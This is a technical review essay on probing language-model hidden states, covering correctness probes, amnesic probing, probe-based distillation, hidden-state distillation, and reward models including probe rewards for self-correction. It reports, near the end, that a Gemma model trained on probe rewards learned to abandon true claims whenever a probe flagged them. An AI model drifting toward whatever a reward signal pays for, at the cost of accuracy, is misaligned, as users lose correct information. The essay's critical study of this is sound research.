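Training the same probe on a different model can help separate what is particular to the first model from what any capable model would represent. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison with whole models, fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question whether a given model would answer it correctly. The accuracies they highlight are 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, so having the same weights as the model under study did not help. When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

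In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons could hide a signal found only in a model's own states. They trained linear probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B would each answer a question correctly, using hidden states recorded while either that model or another one read the question. On the full test sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. However, two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's states could predict Llama's success by detecting Gemma's.

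Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to detect when the other model was right and predict the opposite. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now did better than probes on the other model's states in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage began around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers. Mathematics questions still showed no advantage, which suggests that the difficulty of a mathematical problem can be read from the hidden states of any model of this size.

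The private signal seems to be real but weak. The factual advantage was about 5% of the distance between the other probe's AUC and a perfect score. When Ashuach and colleagues added a fourth, larger model, most differences in AUC were only 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The largest, for Gemma on TriviaQA, was 6.8% of the remaining distance, which implies AUCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the best alternative, both close to guessing. The choice of questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's own success points to the wrong answer on these questions.

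All these studies predict whether a model will answer correctly, but a training label has to indicate which answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to rank answers to the same question, so the tendency of different models to find the same questions hard cannot explain their result. A probe on another model's hidden states might still rank those answers equally well.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

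Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from a model's representations and measuring how its behaviour changed. The simplest form of removal deletes the part of a hidden state h that lies along a linear probe's weight vector w:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

Removing the component of a hidden state h that lies along a linear probe's weight vector w leaves a new state h′. The product w · h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. If the model's predictions change when h′ replaces h, they depended on something along that direction. In experiments on BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the task.

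*Refit the Probe* warns in its full title that deleting one direction can give the wrong answer. If a hidden state stores the same number in two places and one copy is deleted, the old probe will fail, but the model can still use the other copy, and a newly trained probe would find it. New probes therefore have to be trained after each deletion, and the deletions repeated until the new probes fail too. Deletion can also damage unrelated information that lies along the same direction, so a fair test compares its effect with that of deleting random directions.

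Another way to test a direction is to shift activations along it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses labelled question-answer pairs to find directions in the outputs of certain attention heads that are associated with true statements, and shifts the activations along them while the model writes. If answers become more truthful, the later layers respond to those directions. This does not show that the model normally uses them to check its answers. The same limit applies to KAPPA, which writes a probe's answer into the hidden state.

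More recent interventions suggest that probes for truth may partly detect something else. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The association helps the model answer correctly where Obama studied, but may also lead it to answer that he was born in Chicago. To find errors of this kind, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the output distribution changed. They classified an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

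Corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, or those of the last token, had similar effects on correct answers and on errors driven by associations, but much weaker effects on other errors. In Llama 3 8B, detectors distinguished the other errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, whether true or false.

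These harder errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes in their data, so a probe could miss most of them and still have a high overall AUC. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A probe used for labelling could therefore mark as correct the misconceptions that the model repeats most confidently.

### Does the source of the labels matter?

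One can argue that this distinction doesn't matter for training a student, since a correct label is equally useful whether the model worked out the answer or the probe learned the task. Training a predictor on a few gold labels and using it to label more data is worthwhile in itself. Hidden states may also help a probe that learns the task, because they supply features that a new network would need many more labels to learn. On this view, one should follow Pimentel and colleagues and choose the most accurate probe.

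But if the probe has learned the task itself, it isn't passing the teacher's knowledge to the student, and the argument that the output layer loses the teacher's answer is no longer a reason to use a probe. A classifier trained on a plain text encoder with the same gold labels might label as well with far less compute. Seo and colleagues' results show that a tiny encoder can come close to a probe when the training and test questions share topics, but *Structured but Silent* shows that it can do much worse when the wording is misleading. So any comparison of probes and encoders has to use the kind of data that needs labels.

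Where a probe's answers come from depends partly on the task. A probe cannot learn whom a new person married from two thousand questions about other people's spouses. When the probe of Gekhman and colleagues picks the right name for someone new, the fact must have come from the model, unless the wording gives it away. The rules of algebra, by contrast, are the same in every problem, so a large probe could learn some of them from gold labels. Brown and Russell's probe had 53 million parameters, which makes it harder to tell how much of their gain on algebra came from the teacher.

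## Do students learn more from probe labels than from a teacher's outputs?

Brown and Russell trained small student models on probe labels, a method they call Probe-KD. On average, these students did better than students trained on the teacher's outputs but slightly worse than students trained on gold labels alone. The probe needs gold labels too, so the comparison with gold-label training matters more to anyone deciding whether to use a probe.

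### How Probe-KD works

The method has four steps:

1. Run the teacher once on each training question and save the last-token hidden states of all its layers, which makes 100,352 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
2. Train a probe to predict the gold label from those numbers, then freeze it.
3. Divide the probe's logits by a temperature of 2 and apply softmax, which gives a soft label p_probe.
4. Train the student, which sees only the text of the question, to minimise

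L = 0.7 · KL(p_probe ‖ p_student) + 0.3 · CE(gold label, student)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's probabilities and the student's, both at temperature 2. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy on the gold label. One variant trains its probe without labels, using contrast-consistent search, but its student still trains on gold labels through the second term.

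Suppose A is the right answer to a question with five options. The probe's logits are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the student still gives every option a probability of 0.2. At temperature 2, the probe's probabilities are about 0.56 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.08 for each of the others. The divergence is 0.37 and the cross-entropy is −log 0.2, or 1.61, so the loss is 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.74.

The gold label has more influence than the probe term here, even though the probe term has the larger weight. The gold label pushes up the student's logit for A with a gradient of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the probe term. The temperature weakens the probe term's gradient. Many distillation losses compensate by multiplying that term by the square of the temperature, but Brown and Russell's formula does not.

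### Results on four benchmarks

The main student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters that picks an answer option but can't write text. Brown and Russell trained it on algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), with roughly 1,100 to 2,300 training questions per dataset.

The probe was more accurate than the teacher on all four benchmarks, scoring 50.3% against 44.7% on AQuA, 73.5% against 71.4% on MMLU, 91.2% against 89.7% on ARC-Challenge, and 97.2% against 96.6% on ARC-Easy. A linear probe did as well on AQuA, at 50.6%, so the larger probe's extra capacity can't explain the gain there. The comparison still favours the probes, because they were trained on all the gold labels, while the teacher's prompt contained only five solved examples.

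The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds, with the mean of the four benchmarks in the last column. Label smoothing trains on gold labels but takes a little probability from the right answer and spreads it equally over the others. Patient distillation uses several of the teacher's intermediate layers.

| Source of training signal | AQuA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Mean |
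|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 29.3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| Gold labels, smoothed | 27.6 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 33.8 | 46.7 |
| Teacher's outputs | 26.6 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 24.5 | 44.1 |
| Teacher's hidden states | 27.4 | 38.6 | 69.7 | 29.6 | 41.3 |
| Patient distillation | 27.6 | 51.5 | 74.6 | 25.7 | 44.9 |
| Linear probe | 29.3 | 51.5 | 74.3 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 29.4 | 50.1 | 75.1 | 30.7 | 46.3 |
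| Probe trained without labels | 28.5 | 49.7 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

In Brown and Russell's results, students trained on the better probe's labels trail those trained on gold labels by 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.1 on MMLU and 0.4 on average. This contradicts their claim that Probe-KD consistently matches or exceeds training on gold labels across all four benchmarks. They also describe label smoothing, which needs no teacher, as substantially worse than Probe-KD, but it averages 0.4 points more.

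Students trained on probe labels score an average of 2.2 points higher than students trained on the teacher's outputs, but most of that advantage comes from MMLU. On the other three benchmarks, it averages 0.9 points. On MMLU, the student trained on outputs scored 24.5%, no better than guessing among four options, even though the teacher was right 71.4% of the time. The teacher's mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain such a low score, so something else may have gone wrong in training.

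### How much of this is noise?

AQuA's standard test set has only 254 questions, so the score of one student that is right 29.4% of the time has a standard error of √(0.294 × 0.706 / 254), or 2.9 percentage points. Averaging over five seeds reduces this only to the extent that the five students make different mistakes. The standard error of the gap between probe labels and the teacher's outputs is therefore between about 1.8 and 4.0 points. The gap is 2.8 points, at most 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The 0.1-point lead of probe labels over gold labels is negligible.

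Some of the results that go against Probe-KD could also be due to chance, such as the 2.2-point deficit on ARC-Challenge, which has about 1,200 test questions. On this evidence, probe labels and gold labels may be equally good for these students. The AQuA students are also all weak. Guessing would get 20% of the questions right, and their teacher gets 44.7%.

Brown and Russell say that probe labels help most when training data is scarce. On AQuA, students trained on probe labels beat those trained on the teacher's outputs by 2.4 points with 333 training questions, 3.0 with 1,000, 7.5 with 1,667 and 2.8 with 2,000. The 7.5-point lead arose because the accuracy of the student trained on outputs fell from 26.5% with 1,333 questions to 21.5% with 1,667. It was back at 26.6% with 2,000. More training data should not hurt that much, so the drop is probably noise.

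The paper also says that larger students gain more from probe labels, but its table shows no such pattern. The lead of probe labels over the teacher's outputs was 0.9 points for the student with 86 million parameters, 2.8 at 149 million, −0.3 at 304 million and 0.7 at 395 million.

Changing the teacher gives a better hint about where the benefit comes from. A student trained on probe labels reached 27.5% accuracy with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) as the teacher, compared with 29.4% with Qwen (7 billion). One would expect such a small gap if the gold labels used to train the probe mattered more than what the teacher knew.

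### Better labels, similar students

Anyone with enough gold labels to train a probe could fine-tune the teacher instead. Brown and Russell tried this with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The teacher's accuracy on AQuA rose from 44.7% to 52.3%, slightly above the probe's 50.3%. But a student trained on the fine-tuned teacher's outputs reached only 27.8%, compared with 26.6% for one trained on the original teacher's outputs and 29.4% for one trained on the probe's labels. A student trained on labels from a probe on the fine-tuned teacher reached 28.7%.

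The students' scores all lie within 2.8 points of each other, which is too close to support the paper's conclusion that probes extract knowledge that fine-tuning can't pass on through ordinary distillation. A simpler reading is that label accuracy did not limit these students. The teacher improved by 7.6 points but its student improved by only 1.2, and even the student trained on gold labels, which are correct by definition, scored only 29.3%. An 86-million-parameter encoder may be unable to learn much algebra from 2,000 examples, however they are labeled.

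Probe-KD's design also leaves little for the probe to add. Every question the student trains on already has a gold label, and the probe labels the same questions it was trained on. With 53 million parameters and 20 passes over about 2,000 questions, the probe may have nearly memorised their answers. Its labels would then mostly be softened copies of the gold labels, and its accuracy on new questions would be a poor guide to the labels the student received. Splitting the training questions into parts and labelling each part with a probe trained on the others would avoid this.

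The probe has a clearer advantage in training time. It trained in under five minutes on saved hidden states, while fine-tuning the teacher took a few hours on a B200, a recent data-centre GPU.

### Calibration improved more than accuracy

On AQuA, the student trained on the teacher's outputs had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, so it picked up much of the teacher's overconfidence. The student trained on probe labels had an average confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%. Training on probe labels thus reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6, a far larger change than any of the differences in accuracy on that benchmark.

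This is the paper's best evidence that the choice between probe labels and outputs matters, but it doesn't show that hidden states are necessary, because Brown and Russell don't include a baseline that uses the same gold labels to fit one temperature for the teacher's outputs. That would lower the teacher's confidence without changing any of its answers.

### Copying hidden states

If hidden states contain more useful information than outputs, one could also train the student to reproduce them directly, without a probe. FitNets (Romero et al., 2015) did this for image networks in two phases. In the first, the student was trained together with a small extra network that mapped the student's middle-layer activations to the teacher's. The second phase was ordinary distillation. TinyBERT (2020), a method for language encoders, matched hidden states and attention patterns across the layers as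 well as outputs.

Brown and Russell's student trained on hidden states, which follows TinyBERT, had the lowest average in their comparison. They suggest that this training treats all the information in a hidden state as equally valuable, whereas a probe picks out what matters for the task. Others have had better results when teacher and student resemble each other. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that matching intermediate layers generally helped across six tasks and three architectures, and that the choice of layers hardly mattered.

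*DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) instead decoded a handful of evenly spaced layers with the logit lens and matched the resulting token probabilities. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response overlaps with a reference text, a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters scored 21.1, compared with 17.7 for ordinary distillation. A TinyLlama student scored 25.5, compared with 23.8 for ordinary distillation and 24.6 for the best method that used only the final layer.

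### OPRD and the noise in output distillation

OPRD, the method of Yang and colleagues, matches hidden states on text that the student writes itself. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. The cheapest version looks only at the token the student happened to write. A second version uses the student's 16 most likely tokens, and a third the whole vocabulary. OPRD replaces the probabilities with

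L = average over layers and positions of |h_student − h_teacher|² / d

where d is the width of the hidden states. Yang and colleagues applied this to all 28 layers and the last 2,000 tokens of each response. Subtracting the states makes sense here because the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the student after further reinforcement learning, so each coordinate still means much the same in both models. The table shows accuracy in per cent on competition mathematics, averaged over 16 responses per problem.

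| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 32.9 | 21.9 | 62.2 | 39.0 |
| Distillation on the sampled token | 42.3 | 33.5 | 77.0 | 50.9 |
| Distillation on 16 tokens | 47.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 | 52.5 |
| OPRD | 49.8 | 34.6 | 79.1 | 54.5 |
| Teacher | 50.8 | 35.6 | 79.5 | 55.3 |

OPRD nearly reached the teacher's accuracy. It took 563 minutes to train, compared with about 813 for the other two, and used less memory because it never computes scores for the whole vocabulary. But the two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so the lead of 2.7 points on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem.

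Yang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to information in the hidden state that the unembedding discards. When they combined output distillation with OPRD in different proportions, the output loss fell to about zero in every run, but the runs with more OPRD were more accurate. They infer that the students still differed from the teacher in hidden-state directions that do not affect the output.

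Directions in the hidden state that are truly invisible in the output can't explain a difference in the students' accuracy. By the rank argument, a typical model has at most one such direction in its last layer, and moving along it changes no token's probability. Two models that assign the same next-token probabilities after every possible text will write the same responses equally often, so their expected accuracy is the same. If the students differed in accuracy, their outputs must have differed somewhere, even though the average loss was close to zero. Matching hidden states may still make the teacher's behaviour easier to learn, even when the teacher's outputs contain the same information.

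Their second explanation is noise, and it has more support. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. In sampled-token distillation, the reward for a token is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. If the student samples the first token, the reward is 0.59, and the update raises the first token's logit by 0.29 (times the learning rate) and lowers the second's by the same amount. If it samples the second, the reward is −1.61, and the logits move in the same directions but by 0.80. The updates average to the correct value, but one is almost three times as large as the other.

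Song and colleagues (2026), in *KL for a KL*, reduce this noise without using hidden states. They subtract the average reward, which is the negative of the divergence between the two distributions. In the example, the average is −0.51, so the rewards become 1.10 and −1.10, and the update is 0.55 whichever token the student samples. With a larger vocabulary, some noise remains. Their method raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points over sampled-token distillation and matched the version that uses the whole vocabulary.

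OPRD's average lead over sampled-token distillation is also 3.6 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it shows that less noise could account for a gain of that size. Distillation on 16 tokens doesn't settle whether less noise explains OPRD's lead, because it removes the sampling noise but ignores every other token, and Oh and colleagues found that it barely improved on the sampled token. A comparison with distillation on the whole vocabulary would help, but Yang and colleagues did not run one. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), using the whole vocabulary raised the share of problems solved within eight tries from 82.1% to 84.1% on one mathematics competition and from 57.3% to 60.0% on another. *DOPD* (2026) also reports that results improved with several tokens instead of the sampled token, and improved again with the full vocabulary.

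*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes a related argument about the gradient that passes back through the unembedding. This gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, but the layers below receive only a projection of it, with as many dimensions as the hidden state. To test whether this is harmful, Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, removed further directions from the gradient sent to those layers and left the rest of training unchanged. The experiments did not establish that the normal projection is harmful. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the lower layers still trains the unembedding.

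### When teacher and student differ

Most people use distillation to get a smaller model, whose hidden states differ in width from the teacher's and have unrelated coordinates. For this case, Yang and colleagues built OPRD-Bridge, which compresses each model's hidden states to eight numbers and matches those. The teacher's numbers are its states' values along the eight directions in which they vary most. Before the main training begins, they train a linear map to predict these values from the student's states.

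With a Qwen3-4B teacher and a smaller Qwen3 student, output distillation on sampled tokens raised the student's average accuracy from 2.8% to 15.3%, while OPRD-Bridge raised it to 11.2%. With either method, the student solved 30.8% of problems at least once in 16 tries, and its responses were a third as long with OPRD-Bridge. Yang and colleagues suggest that OPRD-Bridge has lower average accuracy because it never trains the student's unembedding. Running output distillation after OPRD-Bridge raised average accuracy to 13.6%, still below output distillation alone.

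OPRD-Bridge can work where ordinary output distillation can't, such as when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. With a Phi-4-mini teacher, output distillation collapsed, while OPRD-Bridge raised the student's average accuracy from 2.8% to 5.0%. Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger gain in the best of 16 tries, from 4.5% to 21.3%, but the starting figure must be wrong, because the untrained student's reported best-of-16 score on AIMO (3.5%) is lower than its average score (7.5%), which is impossible.

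The evidence for hidden states is stronger when the teacher and student share weights. In *PR-OPD* (2026), the teacher is the same model with extra guidance in its prompt, and the task is household chores in a text-based simulation. Reinforcement learning alone reached 66.4% success. Adding distillation from the teacher's token probabilities lowered this to 57.8%, while aligning hidden states instead raised it to 72.7%. *Right Makes Might* (2026) also found that aligning hidden states improved reinforcement learning on mathematics, while aligning logits did not. However, it kept all other settings the same for both methods, and a loss weight chosen for hidden states may not suit logits.

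### A comparison with equal compute

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) made the most careful comparison of hidden states and outputs, in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained students with 123 million and 735 million parameters from scratch, using a 3.4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and up to 168 billion tokens of web text. They gave every method the same amount of computation and tried the same learning rates and other shared settings for each. Of the two methods that used hidden states, one followed FitNets, matching the middle layers first and the outputs afterwards, and the other matched both throughout.

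The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent at its best settings, averaged over five tests of common sense, science and word prediction.

| Training signal | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 50.4 | 60.3 |
| Teacher's outputs | 52.1 | 61.7 |
| Outputs and hidden states together | 52.3 | 61.5 |
| Hidden states first, then outputs | 51.8 | 61.4 |

The teacher's outputs helped the student, but its hidden states added no consistent benefit. The FitNets-style method predicted web text slightly better than output distillation at every shared setting, but output distillation did badly at most of those settings. Guigon and colleagues suggest that matching the middle layers first may simply give the student a better starting point.

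They give several reasons why earlier studies found gains. Most of those studies gave each method the same number of tokens, although matching hidden states can take more compute per token, and few tuned output distillation as carefully as the new method. Most also fine-tuned encoders that had already been pretrained, which gives the student a clearer target. The study is itself limited to one teacher layer and one family of models. It also can't show whether hidden states would help on a narrow task with gold labels, where a probe can select the relevant part of them.

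### Where probe labels could add value

Probe-KD's experiments don't test the most promising use of probes, which is labelling questions that have no gold labels. AQuA's training set has about 97,000 questions, and Brown and Russell's comparison of training-set sizes stops at 2,000. One could train a probe on 2,000 gold labels, use it to label the other 95,000 questions, and compare a student trained with those labels to one trained on the 2,000 gold labels alone. The probe would mislabel about half of the extra questions, so the method would help only if the benefit of having more questions outweighed the harm from these errors. AQuA has gold labels for all its questions, so training a student on all of them would show the most that better labels could achieve.

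The teacher's own outputs, a fine-tuned teacher and a plain text classifier could all label the same 95,000 questions, so the probe's labels should be compared with labels from each. The fine-tuned teacher was slightly more accurate than the probe on AQuA. The probe's advantage would be that it takes little compute to train. However, it needs a model with open weights, and storing the hidden states from all 28 layers takes about 400 kilobytes per question, or 38 gigabytes for the whole set.

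Probe labels also work for students with any width, architecture or tokenizer, because a label is just a probability for each answer. This is an advantage over matching the teacher's hidden states or whole output distributions, but not over training on its probabilities for A, B, C and D, which any student can use just as easily.

The evidence for probe labels is most direct when the teacher is badly calibrated, since training on them in Probe-KD brought the student's confidence much closer to its accuracy. The probe adds little here if rescaling the teacher's outputs with the same gold labels would work as well.

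## Can a probe serve as a reward in reinforcement learning?

The reward models that developers already use to train language models are close relatives of probes. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number for how good the response is. The usual design starts from a language model, removes the unembedding, and puts a single vector u in its place:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

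Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after the last token of the response. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the preferred response has a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With the rewards the other way round, it is 1.70.

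The formula for r is that of a linear probe with a single output, but training a reward model usually changes the rest of the network (the backbone) along with u, so it can create useful features as well as read existing ones. An accurate reward model is therefore no evidence that the original hidden states contained the information. Some designs are closer to a true probe. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps updating its reward model during reinforcement learning, but freezes the backbone and changes only the final layer. This saves computation. The paper also argues that errors are likely to be in the final layer, because it depends entirely on the preference data, whereas the backbone learned general features from a vast amount of text.

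### A linear layer or the model's own probabilities

One can also get a reward from a language model without adding anything to it. If π is the model after training on preferences and π_ref is the model before, the implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where β is a fixed positive number. If training raised the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.004 and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. This formula underlies direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

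Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why implicit rewards tend to rank new responses worse than a linear layer does. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same loss. The table shows how often each kind gave the preferred response the higher reward, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

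| Trained on | Tested on | Linear layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New responses of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

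The linear layer did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. It had no consistent advantage on new subjects, and after training on chat it did 10 points worse on mathematics and code.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the linear layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only 2% correctly. That is far below chance, which means training had pushed the paraphrases' implicit rewards in the wrong direction.

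Their explanation comes from working out what one training step does to a response outside the training data. Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer changes. For the linear layer, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of a new response by

Δr = η · g · h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the pair right. The words of the new response affect this only through its hidden state. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar hidden state, so its reward rises too.

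The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response. Suppose the hidden states are fixed and the responses are single tokens, with "Yes" preferred and "No" rejected. Training raises log π(Yes) − log π(No). The normalising constant of the softmax cancels in that difference, so only the unembedding rows for "Yes" and "No" change. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, and their log probabilities shift by the same amount. Their rewards therefore remain equal, and training never teaches the model to prefer "Sure" to "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses and fixed hidden states. In their experiments, the responses were longer and every weight could change, but implicit rewards were still less robust to new wording.

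They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They used a task where recognising a correct answer is much easier than producing one: finding a route through a network of points that visits each one once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model learned to recognise correct routes without learning to produce them. It ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the linear layer's 98.0%, but never produced a correct route.

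Razin and colleagues also tried a reward computed by asking the model whether a response is good and taking the probability of "Yes". They found that their main conclusions about the linear layer held for this reward too, although it comes from the output distribution, much like the P(True) score that Gekhman and colleagues used. The weakness is therefore specific to scoring a response by the probability of its own words and does not extend to all scores based on outputs.

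### Small rewards on a frozen model

If the backbone stays frozen, a reward model can be tiny. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built one called SWIFT that reads the hidden states a model produces while it solves a problem. For each token t, SWIFT joins the states of all layers end to end and applies two linear functions. One gives a reward r_t, and the other, squeezed to between 0 and 1, gives a weight g_t. The score for the whole solution is the weighted average

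R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

so tokens that matter more for correctness can count for more. On Llama 3.1 8B this takes about 270,000 parameters, compared with roughly 7 to 13 billion for the reward models it competed with.

Guo and colleagues used SWIFT to choose among sampled solutions. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Llama was right 47.2% of the time with one sample. Choosing from 64 samples with SWIFT raised this to 62.6%, while the best of six published reward models reached 53.4%. SWIFT had an advantage because it had been trained on the same model's solutions to 6,000 problems from the same dataset. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one of the other reward models on such solutions too. Averaged over three language models and three sample sizes, the fine-tuned reward model scored 51.1% on MATH and SWIFT scored 57.5%. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the fine-tuned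 reward model scored 88.4% and SWIFT 89.0%.

A linear probe on frozen hidden states can match or beat a fine-tuned reward model on familiar problems. Guo and colleagues report that SWIFT can also work from logits alone, so part of its advantage may come from labels that fit the task rather than from information in the hidden states. Choosing the best of 64 samples also puts much less optimization pressure on a reward than reinforcement learning, which may score millions of responses and update the model after every batch.

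Reinforcement learning can also use hidden states to estimate value. The value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer. Many algorithms use such estimates to determine which parts of a long response deserve credit for a reward that arrives only at the end. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a probe with one hidden layer to predict value. This method compares each prediction with the next, and the final prediction with the outcome. Suppose the probe predicts 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 at three successive points and the answer is right, which counts as 1. Without discounting, the errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training reduces the sum of their squares.

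The probe predicted success about as well from less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state as from all of them. To test whether the model itself used these numbers, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on MATH problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing a random 1% left it at 77.0%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy rose slightly, from 42.6% to 46.2%. The model evidently depends on those numbers for reasoning, but this does not show that it uses them as estimates of value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou acknowledge that the numbers may overlap with entries that have unusually large activations, and removing those could lower accuracy for other reasons.

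### Teaching a model to correct itself

The most ambitious use of probes as rewards so far comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce false claims in the long answers that Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, gives to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, can check such claims using web search, but reinforcement learning would need millions of checks. So the researchers paid once to have Gemini label a large dataset, and trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict those labels.

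Their system works as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and a localisation probe predicts for each token whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before. This divides the answer into claims.
2. A classification probe reads the hidden states across each claim and estimates the probability that it is false. The system flags claims that score at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and write a short continuation that does so.
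4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that this continuation resolves the error. During training, these reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text that the model in training has written.
5. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates as rewards.

In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block a merger of the two companies, but in 2019. The model then retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of such a decision in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. A full correction would also have given the right year.

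The original Gemma was bad at fixing its unsupported claims. Gemini examined about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers and found 23% of the claims unsupported, or about 15 per answer. When prompted to reconsider these, Gemma maintained 39%, tried to correct 48%, and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections that Gemini graded succeeded, but 69% of the retractions were right.

A probe score alone would make a poor reward, because it measures only whether the continuation deals with the error. The frozen Gemma therefore also judges, in text, whether the continuation is readable and specific. An unreadable continuation earns −0.2 and a vague one earns nothing. Maintaining a flagged claim also earns nothing. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they earn at most 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections, and an added term steers the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

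Prasad and colleagues use more powerful probes than the linear ones in most studies, although they describe them as having very low expressivity. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to combine information from many tokens. The reward probes also needed about 490,000 graded corrections and 138,000 graded retractions as labels.

### What the training added

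The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, a net figure that combines several effects. The original Gemma made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer. After training, with no corrections inserted, it averaged 15.8, a reduction of 10%.

The largest part, 35 percentage points, came from inserting the model's corrections and retractions into the answer while it was still writing, which brought the number of false claims down to 9.6. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the error, and it may also make the model more cautious. The corrections and retractions themselves fixed or withdrew about 3.1 of the remaining false claims, but they also altered 0.9 true claims per answer that the classification probe had flagged by mistake. The net gain of 2.2 claims accounts for the last 13 points.

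Those altered true claims are a drawback of the reward's design. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained almost none. Maintaining a claim never earned any reward, so the model learned to abandon claims whenever the probe flagged them.

Other versions of the experiment show that the monitoring system is useful without any training. Where the researchers do not state a total, the figures below are calculated from their detailed results.

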